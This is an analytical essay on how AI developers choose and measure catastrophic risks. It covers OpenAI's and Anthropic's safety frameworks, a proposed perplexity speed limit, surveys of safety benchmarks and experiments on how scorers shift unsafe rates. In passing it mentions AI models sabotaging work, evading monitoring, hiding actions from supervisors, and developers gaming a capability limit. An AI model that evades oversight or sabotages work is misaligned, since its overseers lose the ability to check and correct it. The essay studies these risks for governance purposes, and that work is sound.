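OpenAI removed persuasion from the policy. It wrote that many of the problems persuasion raises need societal solutions, that the policy covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It said it would now handle them through rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

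Persuasion might fail the third and fifth criteria even if OpenAI had a perfect test for it, because a propaganda campaign seldom kills thousands of people and others can often expose and counter it. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that OpenAI dropped persuasion because it could not measure it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the decision but expresses some worry about models' ability to manipulate and deceive. Measurability may still have played a part, because OpenAI defines severe harm by counting deaths, grave injuries and dollars lost. A manipulated election could do grave damage to a country and add little to any of those counts.

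OpenAI also removed the older policy's category for "unknown unknowns". The critique also supports this change, arguing that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. That is probably fair, since a company cannot set a threshold for a danger it has not thought of. But without the category, the policy depends more on its list of risks being right.

### Quick tests first, deep dives on request

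Within the tracked areas, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model and more resource-intensive tests on some. The automated tests, called "scalable evaluations", measure proxies for a capability threshold. For each one, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score it takes as a sign that the model may be dangerous. The more intensive tests, called "deep dives", can include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies in biology and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI says it can now improve models without as much new training, so it wants tests that keep up with the pace of its releases.

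The results of the automatic tests go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence. If the model stayed below the indicative thresholds, the committee may recommend no further action. For "Critical" capabilities, the most dangerous level, it can choose when to order deep dives on models whose automatic results suggest they are at or near the threshold.

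Using a quick test to decide which versions get an expensive review is sensible, and doctors do the same when they order a biopsy only after a worrying scan. But it can hide the dangerous versions that the quick test misses. Suppose the recipe company tests 100 versions of its assistant, 20 of which are dangerous. A quick test flags 15 of the dangerous versions and 10 of the safe ones. The company sends only these 25 to a dietitian, who confirms 15 and clears 10. The company's records then show ten false alarms and no missed dangerous versions, because no dietitian reviewed the five that the quick test missed. The company may even decide that the test is too strict and loosen it.

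The remedy is to look closely at some versions that passed. If the company picked 10 of the 75 unflagged versions at random, the dietitian would have about a 52 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the five. OpenAI mentions "periodic deeper dives that validate those scalable evaluations", and says in its announcement that they are meant to ensure the automatic tests are "measuring the right things". But its testing rules set no schedule for these checks and don't require any for models with low scores. Whether the deep dives would catch a bad proxy depends on when OpenAI chooses to do them, and on which models.

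OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that a developer needs an upper bound. If a model scores 40 on a test where 50 signals danger, its real ability could still be 50 or higher. The critique recommends adding a safety buffer to allow for what better methods might reveal, and notes that OpenAI doesn't mention one.

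### When regulators influence the list

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second policy to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, mainly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The older policy remains in force. The new *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. For most of these, OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing capability.

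| Danger | Policy of April 2025 | Policy of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, with thresholds | Three tiers |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked, with thresholds | Three tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, with thresholds | Three tiers, within loss of control |
| Other loss of control | Research categories | Three tiers, described as exploratory |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Listed, without tiers of their own |
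| Persuasion and manipulation | Left out | Listed as exploratory, without tiers |

OpenAI had removed influence operations and election interference from one policy, but they reappeared in the other as harmful manipulation. The new policy also sets a much lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident.

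OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be for the other three categories, but for manipulation it is still in the "early stages of developing an approach". It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. A good argument for this is that an influence operation needs many accounts, a target audience and weeks of coordination, and a test of a single model's answers would show none of these. A convincing political essay also looks much the same whether a student or a propagandist asked for it.

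However, monitoring begins after a model is released, so it cannot inform the decision to release it. A company also sees only what happens on its own service, and may never learn what happens to text that a user copies elsewhere. The monitoring team must also choose what to look for, so it is open to the same bias as the people who design tests.

When a law or code sets the list of dangers, a company can't remove one by finding that it fails the company's own criteria. The company has to write something about each danger, even if only that its approach is exploratory. Readers can then see the gap, which is close to what Rudén and Hansson wanted from chemical companies. But listing a danger doesn't create a test for it, and a legal list may also encourage companies to stop at the dangers regulators thought of.

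The missing tiers matter because of how OpenAI handles doubt. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Chemical regulators use similar cautious defaults, but this one works only where a threshold exists. A biological weapons test too weak to rule out the risk can therefore lead to stronger safeguards, but the rule never applies to manipulation, which has no threshold. As a result, the rule best protects people against the dangers OpenAI has already learned to describe and test.

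### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to apply certain safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels. The reliability of such a commitment depends on the company's ability to tell when a model has reached the level in question.

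In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, partly because it often could not tell whether a model had passed a risk threshold. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 described a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had clearly approached a threshold but the company had substantial doubts about whether they had passed it (Anthropic, 2026). For biological weapons, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those results were not strong evidence that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the matter either. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act.

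Anthropic also attributed the rewrite to a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting its strictest requirements alone. For example, it quoted a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that meeting RAND's highest standard for protecting models against theft was "currently not possible". Anthropic might well have changed the policy even if the tests had given clear answers. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the 2023 original, so other companies have probably run into the same ambiguity.

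Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies less on tests specified in advance and more on written argument. In the latest version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong case that the risk is low. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report with its evidence, its safeguards and an overall assessment. The report must also state the criteria Anthropic used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess, so readers interested in Abraham Kaplan's law can check whether ease of testing is among them.

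One of Anthropic's risk thresholds covers AI systems that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic says that for now it tests only for the automation of AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess" than the rest. Its other reasons are that today's systems are probably good at AI research, and that faster AI research could quickly lead to all the other dangers.

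Under Lidbetter's rule for searching boxes, Anthropic would probably start in the same place, but it would eventually have to move on. The words "for now" suggest that Anthropic intends to move on, but the policy sets no condition for starting to test for, say, weapons research.

Even the ability to automate AI research is hard to assess. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, or looks set to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. Applying this second criterion requires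 estimating how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help.

In a note of 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work. Anthropic looked for other evidence when it saw that its existing measure was failing, whereas a company subject to the law of the instrument would probably have kept reporting the score.

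Arguments also have weaknesses, since a company can choose which evidence to stress. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report omits important information and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, although the trust that helps govern the company can request a review at any time. GovAI concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

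### A speed limit for AI

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to limit AI without listing its dangers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. They would agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and would cross each one only after getting better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

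Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text that it has not seen before. The model reads the text one piece at a time and gives a probability to every possible next piece. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the *n* pieces that actually came next, then

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

If each word in "the cake contains almonds" counts as one piece and a model gives the four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, the product of the probabilities is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

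Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, reports that OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on a collection of the company's internal source code. If this is a natural logarithm, the perplexity was about 2.7.

Developers already compute this measure, because they train language models by reducing their loss in a first stage called pretraining. Pachocki chose it partly because he thinks that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that other techniques mostly harness what this produces. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that pretraining loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Publishing the figures also had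 a drawback, because it showed competitors where OpenAI stood.

Unlike a list of tracked risks, a limit on general ability could hold back dangers that nobody has thought to list. But a perplexity score doesn't show what those dangers are. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A developer would have to find out by other means whether a model just under the limit could help somebody make a weapon.

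Mowshowitz adds that scores are hard to compare between companies, because companies cut text into pieces differently and use different data. Suppose the first model in the cake example had split the same four words into eight pieces and still given the whole text a probability of 1/256. Its perplexity would be the eighth root of 256, which is 2, so it would match the better model without having improved. Regulators could correct for this by measuring per character and using the same texts for everyone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily.

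Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and is rewarded for doing well.

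*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives the figures behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period would hardly have registered.

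Jared Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could stay within the limit by making its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that is extremely capable but never uses the letter Z. If it gave every piece of text containing a Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test would make the product of the probabilities zero and the perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

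The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Jared Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. This resembles Goodhart's law, except that the companies wouldn't need to manipulate the measure, because they would be making progress where nobody was measuring it.

Jared Kaplan wants developers to track three more things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers but much harder to measure. Anthropic had found the last one very subjective in February. Larsen and colleagues point out that perplexity, though flawed, is harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, because it is a concrete number. They support Pachocki's proposal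 as part of a larger scheme, ideally with an independent body to judge compliance, even though they think further training could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself listed advances outside pretraining among the problems with his proposal. He never suggested using perplexity alone. The risk is that negotiators will settle on perplexity, the one number everybody already has, and leave the "other measurements" for later.

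### What a written policy can show about motive

Developers can have an innocent reason to prefer measurable risks in a safety policy. If nobody can tell when a model has crossed a threshold, anyone who wants to release the model can argue that it is not yet close to it.

Anthropic learned this from its first policy, which called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in the scale of training. In a review published in October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish this margin. It could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It then revised the policy to reflect this. Rules that nobody can check tend to be revised in this way, and OpenAI's second criterion is a reasonable precaution against writing them.

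But this argument only justifies leaving a danger without a threshold, not spending less on it or assuming that it is small. A company can pay for research, restrict access to a model or consult outside experts without a test. OpenAI does some of this for its research categories, which suggests that it takes at least some of them seriously. On the whole, the need for workable rules explains OpenAI's criterion better than habit does, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's cautious rule for doubtful cases should not apply to a danger without a threshold. OpenAI could require strong safeguards for such a danger until somebody builds a test, as a chemical regulator can by using a default value.

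The policies don't show why the companies made these choices, because several motives would produce the same text. OpenAI may have written its five criteria first and then applied them, or it may have chosen three areas first and then described what they had in common. A company that wanted fewer restrictions would also favor a long list of criteria, since a risk that fails any one of them is excluded. At least two criteria other than measurability could have excluded persuasion, and OpenAI did not say which ones did.

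Changes in the lists over time would be more informative. If OpenAI starts to track a danger soon after somebody builds a good test for it, while its estimate of the danger stays the same, the test is probably the reason. If OpenAI starts to track a danger when models become more threatening, and builds the test afterwards, the reason is probably severity. The one suggestive case so far is manipulation, which returned to OpenAI's written list in May 2026 without a mature test, in a policy that OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators.

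## What surveys of safety benchmarks and developer reports find

Several research groups have read hundreds of benchmarks and company reports and counted what AI tests measure. The counts are very uneven, which is consistent with the prediction that tests will concentrate on what is easy to score. But the unevenness could have other causes, and the surveys rely mostly on published tests, which may differ from the ones companies use internally.

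### Known and unknown risks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, reviews 210 safety benchmarks. The researchers searched conference papers and preprints for the word "benchmark" alongside a safety term such as "bias" or "red teaming". They read the results in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, after 160 papers, then read 50 more to check. This approach works well for finding the variety of methods in a field but less well for estimating percentages, and the researchers call their counts indicative.

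The benchmarks were sorted by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. The scheme is named after Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary who made the phrase "known unknowns" famous.

| Type of risk | Example of a test | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known known: people watch for it and understand it | Replaying a fixed set of known attacks | 170 |
| Known unknown: people expect it but don't know what form it will take | Searching for new attacks of an expected kind | 33 |
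| Unknown known: other fields have documented it, but safety testers overlook it | Checking how a model copes with data unlike its training data | 5 |
| Unknown unknown: nobody foresaw it | Letting models interact and watching for surprises | 2 |

Eighty-one per cent of the benchmarks test only for risks that their authors had defined in advance. This figure depends on a good deal of judgement. A benchmark that replays old jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, falls in the first row, and one that searches for new jailbreaks falls in the second. The danger is the same, so the label depends partly on the method. The third row, for overlooked risks, is harder to apply. Anyone who writes a benchmark for a risk has already noticed it, so the coders had to judge how much attention everyone else was paying to that risk.

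Two of the researchers practised labelling 10 benchmarks and compared their answers. The whole team then divided up the work, checked each other's labels and settled disagreements by discussion. Each benchmark got one agreed label, but this process doesn't show how often two people would have chosen that label independently.

The 81 per cent figure is also partly a matter of definition, because nobody can write a fixed set of tasks for a danger they haven't imagined. A survey of red-teaming exercises would probably give a much lower figure. Known risks are not always easy to test for either, as OpenAI found with self-copying models.

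In 143 of the benchmarks (68 per cent), the model receives one message and gives one answer. This format is convenient because it is the simplest to run, but it would miss the recipe assistant forgetting allergies. Readers may not notice the omission, because only 72 benchmarks (34 per cent) come with a statement of which risks they leave out.

### Reused questions and simple scoring

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to counting how often researchers use whatever they already have. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

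An expert answered questions about each benchmark, such as how the ability being measured was defined, where the tasks came from and how the answers were scored. A second expert did the same for 46 randomly chosen papers. Their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from random guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. On a question with three possible answers, that means agreeing about 68 per cent of the time, so small differences between the percentages below mean little.

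Seventy-eight per cent of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Contested definitions were common among alignment benchmarks, because people disagree about what makes a model harmless. When a concept is vague, it is easier to rely on whatever tests are already available, since almost any quiz can pass as a test of "harmlessness".

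Many researchers reused existing material. About 43 per cent of the benchmarks included material from earlier benchmarks, and 38 per cent drew on human exams or other existing sources. Bean and colleagues also looked for convenience sampling, in which researchers take their test items from data that is easy to get. They found that 12 per cent of the benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27 per cent relied on it in part.

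A convenient sample of test questions can give misleading results. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems therefore doesn't show how well it handles awkward numbers. However, some researchers reuse an old benchmark to fix its faults, and a shared set of questions makes results easier to compare.

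The scoring was simple too. Of the benchmarks, 81 per cent scored at least some answers by exact match with an answer key, and 41 per cent used no other method. AI judges scored some answers in 17 per cent of the benchmarks, and people scored some in 13 per cent. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, perhaps because most such tasks can't be marked with an answer key.

Yu and colleagues found that 166 of 210 safety benchmarks (79 per cent) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. In 14 of those, the severity grades are justified with earlier research, industry standards or rules on the use of AI. In the other 22, the grades rely on the creators' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or no reason is given for them.

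A pass rate can leave out most of what matters about a risk, including how severe the failures are. Two versions of the recipe assistant that each fail 20 of 500 allergy conversations would both score 96 per cent, even if one version's failures would cause mild rashes and the other's would put guests in hospital.

These figures fit Abraham Kaplan's law better than the figures on known risks do, because they show researchers using data and scoring methods that already existed. They don't show that the resulting scores are wrong. Bean and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed came with some evidence that they measured what they were meant to. Most of these benchmarks measure general abilities such as reasoning, and the survey omits any that companies released without peer review.

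### Benchmark questions and the EU's list of dangers

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which dangers get the most tests by comparing benchmark questions with the EU's code of practice for AI. The code lists 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies that could contribute to large-scale harm.

The researchers chose five benchmarks from the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether a newer set of expert questions would do better. The six contain 194,955 questions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched each question to one or more of the EU's categories. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed well with those of human experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a scale like the one above.

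| EU category | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Making things up ("hallucination") | 104,640 | 53.7% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 18.6% |
| Handling images, sound and other media | 9,502 | 4.9% |
| Using abilities harmfully | 1,857 | 1.0% |
| Lawlessness | 1,353 | 0.7% |
| Long-term planning | 851 | 0.4% |
| Conflict with human intentions | 813 | 0.4% |
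| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 | 0.3% |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 | 0.1% |
| Using tools and computers | 191 | 0.1% |
| Learning new tasks | 169 | 0.1% |
| Cyberattacks | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 | 0.01% |
| Seeking power or resisting control | 15 | 0.01% |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 | 0.01% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.003% |
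| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Conflict with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

Prandi and colleagues blame this imbalance partly on "methodological convenience". They may be right, but they can't show this by counting questions. One benchmark, MMLU, supplies 59 per cent of the questions. It consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, so we wouldn't expect it to test self-copying. MMLU also supplies most of the hallucination questions, because the researchers treated wrong answers to factual questions as hallucinations.

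The paper's choice of benchmarks also lowered the count for weapons. It lists tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, among those that OpenAI and Anthropic report, but doesn't include them in its six benchmarks. The number of questions is also a poor measure of effort. A task in which a model spends hours trying to copy itself to another computer could take longer to build than a thousand quiz questions.

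The high counts also need careful interpretation. Prandi and colleagues grouped the categories into four large dangers and concluded that 88.2 per cent of the questions concern harmful manipulation, compared with 1.7 per cent for weapons, 0.8 per cent for cyberattacks and 0.4 per cent for loss of control. But almost all of the questions counted under manipulation are about hallucination and bias, and a factual error such as a wrong date isn't manipulation. Counting only the questions about manipulation, persuasion and deception reduces the share to 0.3 per cent. This lower figure fits much better with OpenAI's statement that its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage.

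The near-empty rows include biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, which are close to OpenAI's three tracked areas. So a company may put most of its own effort into testing for risks that popular public benchmarks barely cover. Prandi and colleagues knew that companies also commission confidential tests, but objected that these don't belong to any standard system of public accountability. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that nobody has tested for these risks.

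*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the European Commission, describes the range of safety benchmarks as still in development. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks for AI agents and finds that most categories of risk now have some tests. Nine of the benchmarks deal mainly with the safety of several agents working together, but all nine confine the agents to a closed environment with limited tools.

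None of the 40 includes a test of whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises a long conversation to save space. The recipe assistant that forgot an allergy failed in a very similar way. This failure doesn't seem hard to score, since a tester could give the agent a rule, make it summarise the conversation, and see whether it still follows the rule. The test is probably missing because few people had thought of the problem, so a danger can go untested even when testing for it wouldn't be difficult.

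### Developers' reports on social impact

Developers' own reports are better evidence of what developers do, at least in public. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They graded each on seven topics, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation described in enough detail to understand it properly). Two people grading the same item agreed 85 per cent of the time.

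| Topic | Release reports graded above 0 | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data workers and content moderators | 8% | 0 |

(The last column counts each model in each source separately. A vague remark such as "we check for bias" was enough to lift a report above 0.)

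Developers' reporting received an average grade of 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outsiders' reporting. Part of this difference comes from how the reports were selected and graded. The researchers found outside studies by searching for words such as "bias" and "privacy", so those studies naturally evaluated the topics used to find them. Developers' release reports, however, received a 0 for every topic they skipped.

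Reuel and colleagues also interviewed 10 people from organisations that develop models. They concluded that some gaps exist because a topic is hard to measure and others because companies stopped prioritising it. Their clearest example of lost priority is environmental impact, which companies had already shown they could report. The average grade for this reporting fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad.

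Sensitive content is the most widely reported topic. One interviewee said this is because it is easier to define and measure than the other topics, which is Abraham Kaplan's explanation. Others said that companies fear for their reputation if a chatbot produces something offensive. Either reason could lead to a high count, so the count doesn't show which matters more.

Reuel and colleagues list privacy and working conditions among the topics that lack reliable methods. The 162 outside results on privacy seem to conflict with this, and suggest that a company willing to test could have done more. Working conditions are hard for outsiders to study because only the company and its contractors have the records, but the company could publish wages and hours without any new method. One interviewee said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business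 metrics, or if regulation forces us".

### Tests that stay inside companies

A developer may also run tests that it never reports. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, four in industry and one at a university. The industry participants said that the safety evaluations their companies use for important decisions don't include published benchmarks and instead rely on red-teaming, product usage records, and user feedback. One participant described these internal methods as an ecosystem that constantly adapts. By contrast, four of the five participants had never updated a benchmark after publishing it.

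If developers often test internally for risks that public benchmarks don't cover, nobody can infer a company's blind spots from those benchmarks. A company's red team may have spent weeks testing whether a model can hide its actions from its supervisors, even if no published benchmark measures this. But internal tests, like public ones, may favor what is convenient to measure. Users complain about harms they notice and can trace to the product, so other harms may not appear in the feedback or the company's records.

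Five interviews can show that some people work this way, but not how many. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media. They don't name the participants' employers or say how many of the four industry practitioners described each method. Even if the four had been a random sample and all said the same thing, the true share of industry practitioners who work this way could be as low as 47 per cent, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. The participants also worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, so their answers are weak evidence about tests for weapons or cyberattacks.

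Public benchmarks still matter to reported risk because readers see published scores but not internal ones. One participant thought companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign. If so, convenience and self-interest may distort a company's public statements more than its own understanding of the risks.

### How to separate ease from other causes

None of these studies separates the effect of easy scoring from the effects of public concern, secrecy or funding. Reuel and colleagues come closest, but they rely on a few interviews and on their own view of which topics are hard to measure. These causes also tend to occur together. Bias is easy to put into multiple-choice questions, the public worries about it, and academics can study it without a security clearance. The risk from biological weapons is harder to put into such questions and harder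 to study without a clearance, but it frightens people too, and governments pay for research on it.

A better study would start with several hundred specific harms, because the EU's 22 categories are too few to separate so many causes. One panel of experts would rate how severe and how likely each harm is. The researchers couldn't take these ratings from developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 developers' policies and found that none published scores for the severity or probability of its risks. Nine of the 12 monitored only two to four kinds of risk, and most developers didn't explain their choice of risks.

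A second panel would estimate what it would cost to build a reliable scorer for each harm. The researchers would also count news stories, research grants and legal restrictions, and ask companies, in confidence, how many hours they spend testing for each harm. They could then use a statistical model to estimate how much the cost of scoring affects testing among otherwise similar harms. A serious weakness of this study would be that a harm may look cheap to score only because somebody has already spent years building tests for it.

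Tracking whether companies start testing for a harm after someone releases a scoring tool for it would help, but people tend to build tools for harms that already attract attention. Randomly choosing which harms get a tool would avoid that problem. A funder could list 40 neglected harms, pick 20 at random, and pay for a free scoring tool for each. If companies were testing for 12 of those 20 a year later, but only 5 of the other 20, the tools would have raised coverage by about 35 percentage points, with a wide margin of error because there are so few harms. Public concern and secrecy couldn't easily explain the difference, because random selection would have spread them across both groups.

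To find out whether convenience biases reported risk, the funder could then pay experts to measure all 40 harms by slower, more careful methods and compare their findings with what the companies had published. If companies understated the harms that lack scorers more than the harms that have them, the likely reason would be the lack of an easy test.

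## Experiments on how the scoring method changes safety results

If a scorer measures safety well, replacing it with another good one shouldn't change the result much. Researchers can check this without any company's help by saving a model's answers and marking them with several scorers. Any difference in the results must come from the scorers, because the answers are the same.

### Five benchmarks taken apart

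Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, recombined the parts of five benchmarks that measure how often a model gives harmful answers. All five take their lists of harms from AI companies' rules for users, so one might expect them to agree. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated each benchmark's prompts (the requests sent to the model) from its scorer, then marked the answers to every set of prompts with every scorer. This crossed design gives 25 combinations, five of which are the published benchmarks. They tested 13 open models, which anyone can download. Each model answered each prompt only once, so all five scorers marked identical text.

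The scorers use very different standards. The last column below shows the unsafe rate each one assigned to the same set of answers to prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark.

| Scorer taken from | What makes an answer unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It provides some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | about 45% |
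| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It scores at least 4 out of 5 for breaking a usage policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

The 97 per cent failure rate is mainly due to the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which also produced very high failure rates for answers to the other four sets of prompts. Nearly every answer would fail the benchmark as published, so a developer that ran it would learn almost nothing about which of its models was safer.

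That scorer is an extreme case. To find the typical effect, Khan and Hadfield-Menell kept the prompts fixed, changed the scorer, and calculated the standard deviation of the unsafe rates. The median was 0.155, compared with 0.099 when they kept the scorer fixed and changed the prompts. (Unsafe rates of 20 and 51 per cent, for example, each lie 0.155 from their average.) So the choice of scorer seems to matter more than the choice of prompts, but the evidence is weak. Scorers had the larger effect in only 8 of the 13 models, and the p-value was 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 20. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

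The safest and least safe models ranked similarly under every combination of prompts and scorer. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models altered to stop them refusing requests were always among the four least safe. But one model adapted for finance ranged over nine of the 13 places. A benchmark can therefore identify a very unsafe model fairly reliably but is a poor way to choose between two middling ones.

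### Why benchmarks agree about fraud but not privacy

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also examined whether two benchmarks meant to test for the same harm actually do. They ranked the models on fraud prompts from each benchmark and calculated how well the two rankings matched, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They then compared each benchmark's fraud ranking with its own rankings for other harms. If the prompts measure something particular to fraud, fraud rankings from different benchmarks should match better than, say, fraud and malware rankings from the same benchmark.

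| Harm | Match with the same harm in other benchmarks | Match with other harms in the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four of the ten harms passed, and fraud had the widest margin, at only 0.029. Even the fraud scores may therefore mostly reflect a model's general readiness to refuse. For privacy, a model's rank depended much more on the choice of benchmark than on anything the benchmarks had in common. The categories were matched by name, so two sets of "privacy" prompts may cover different things.

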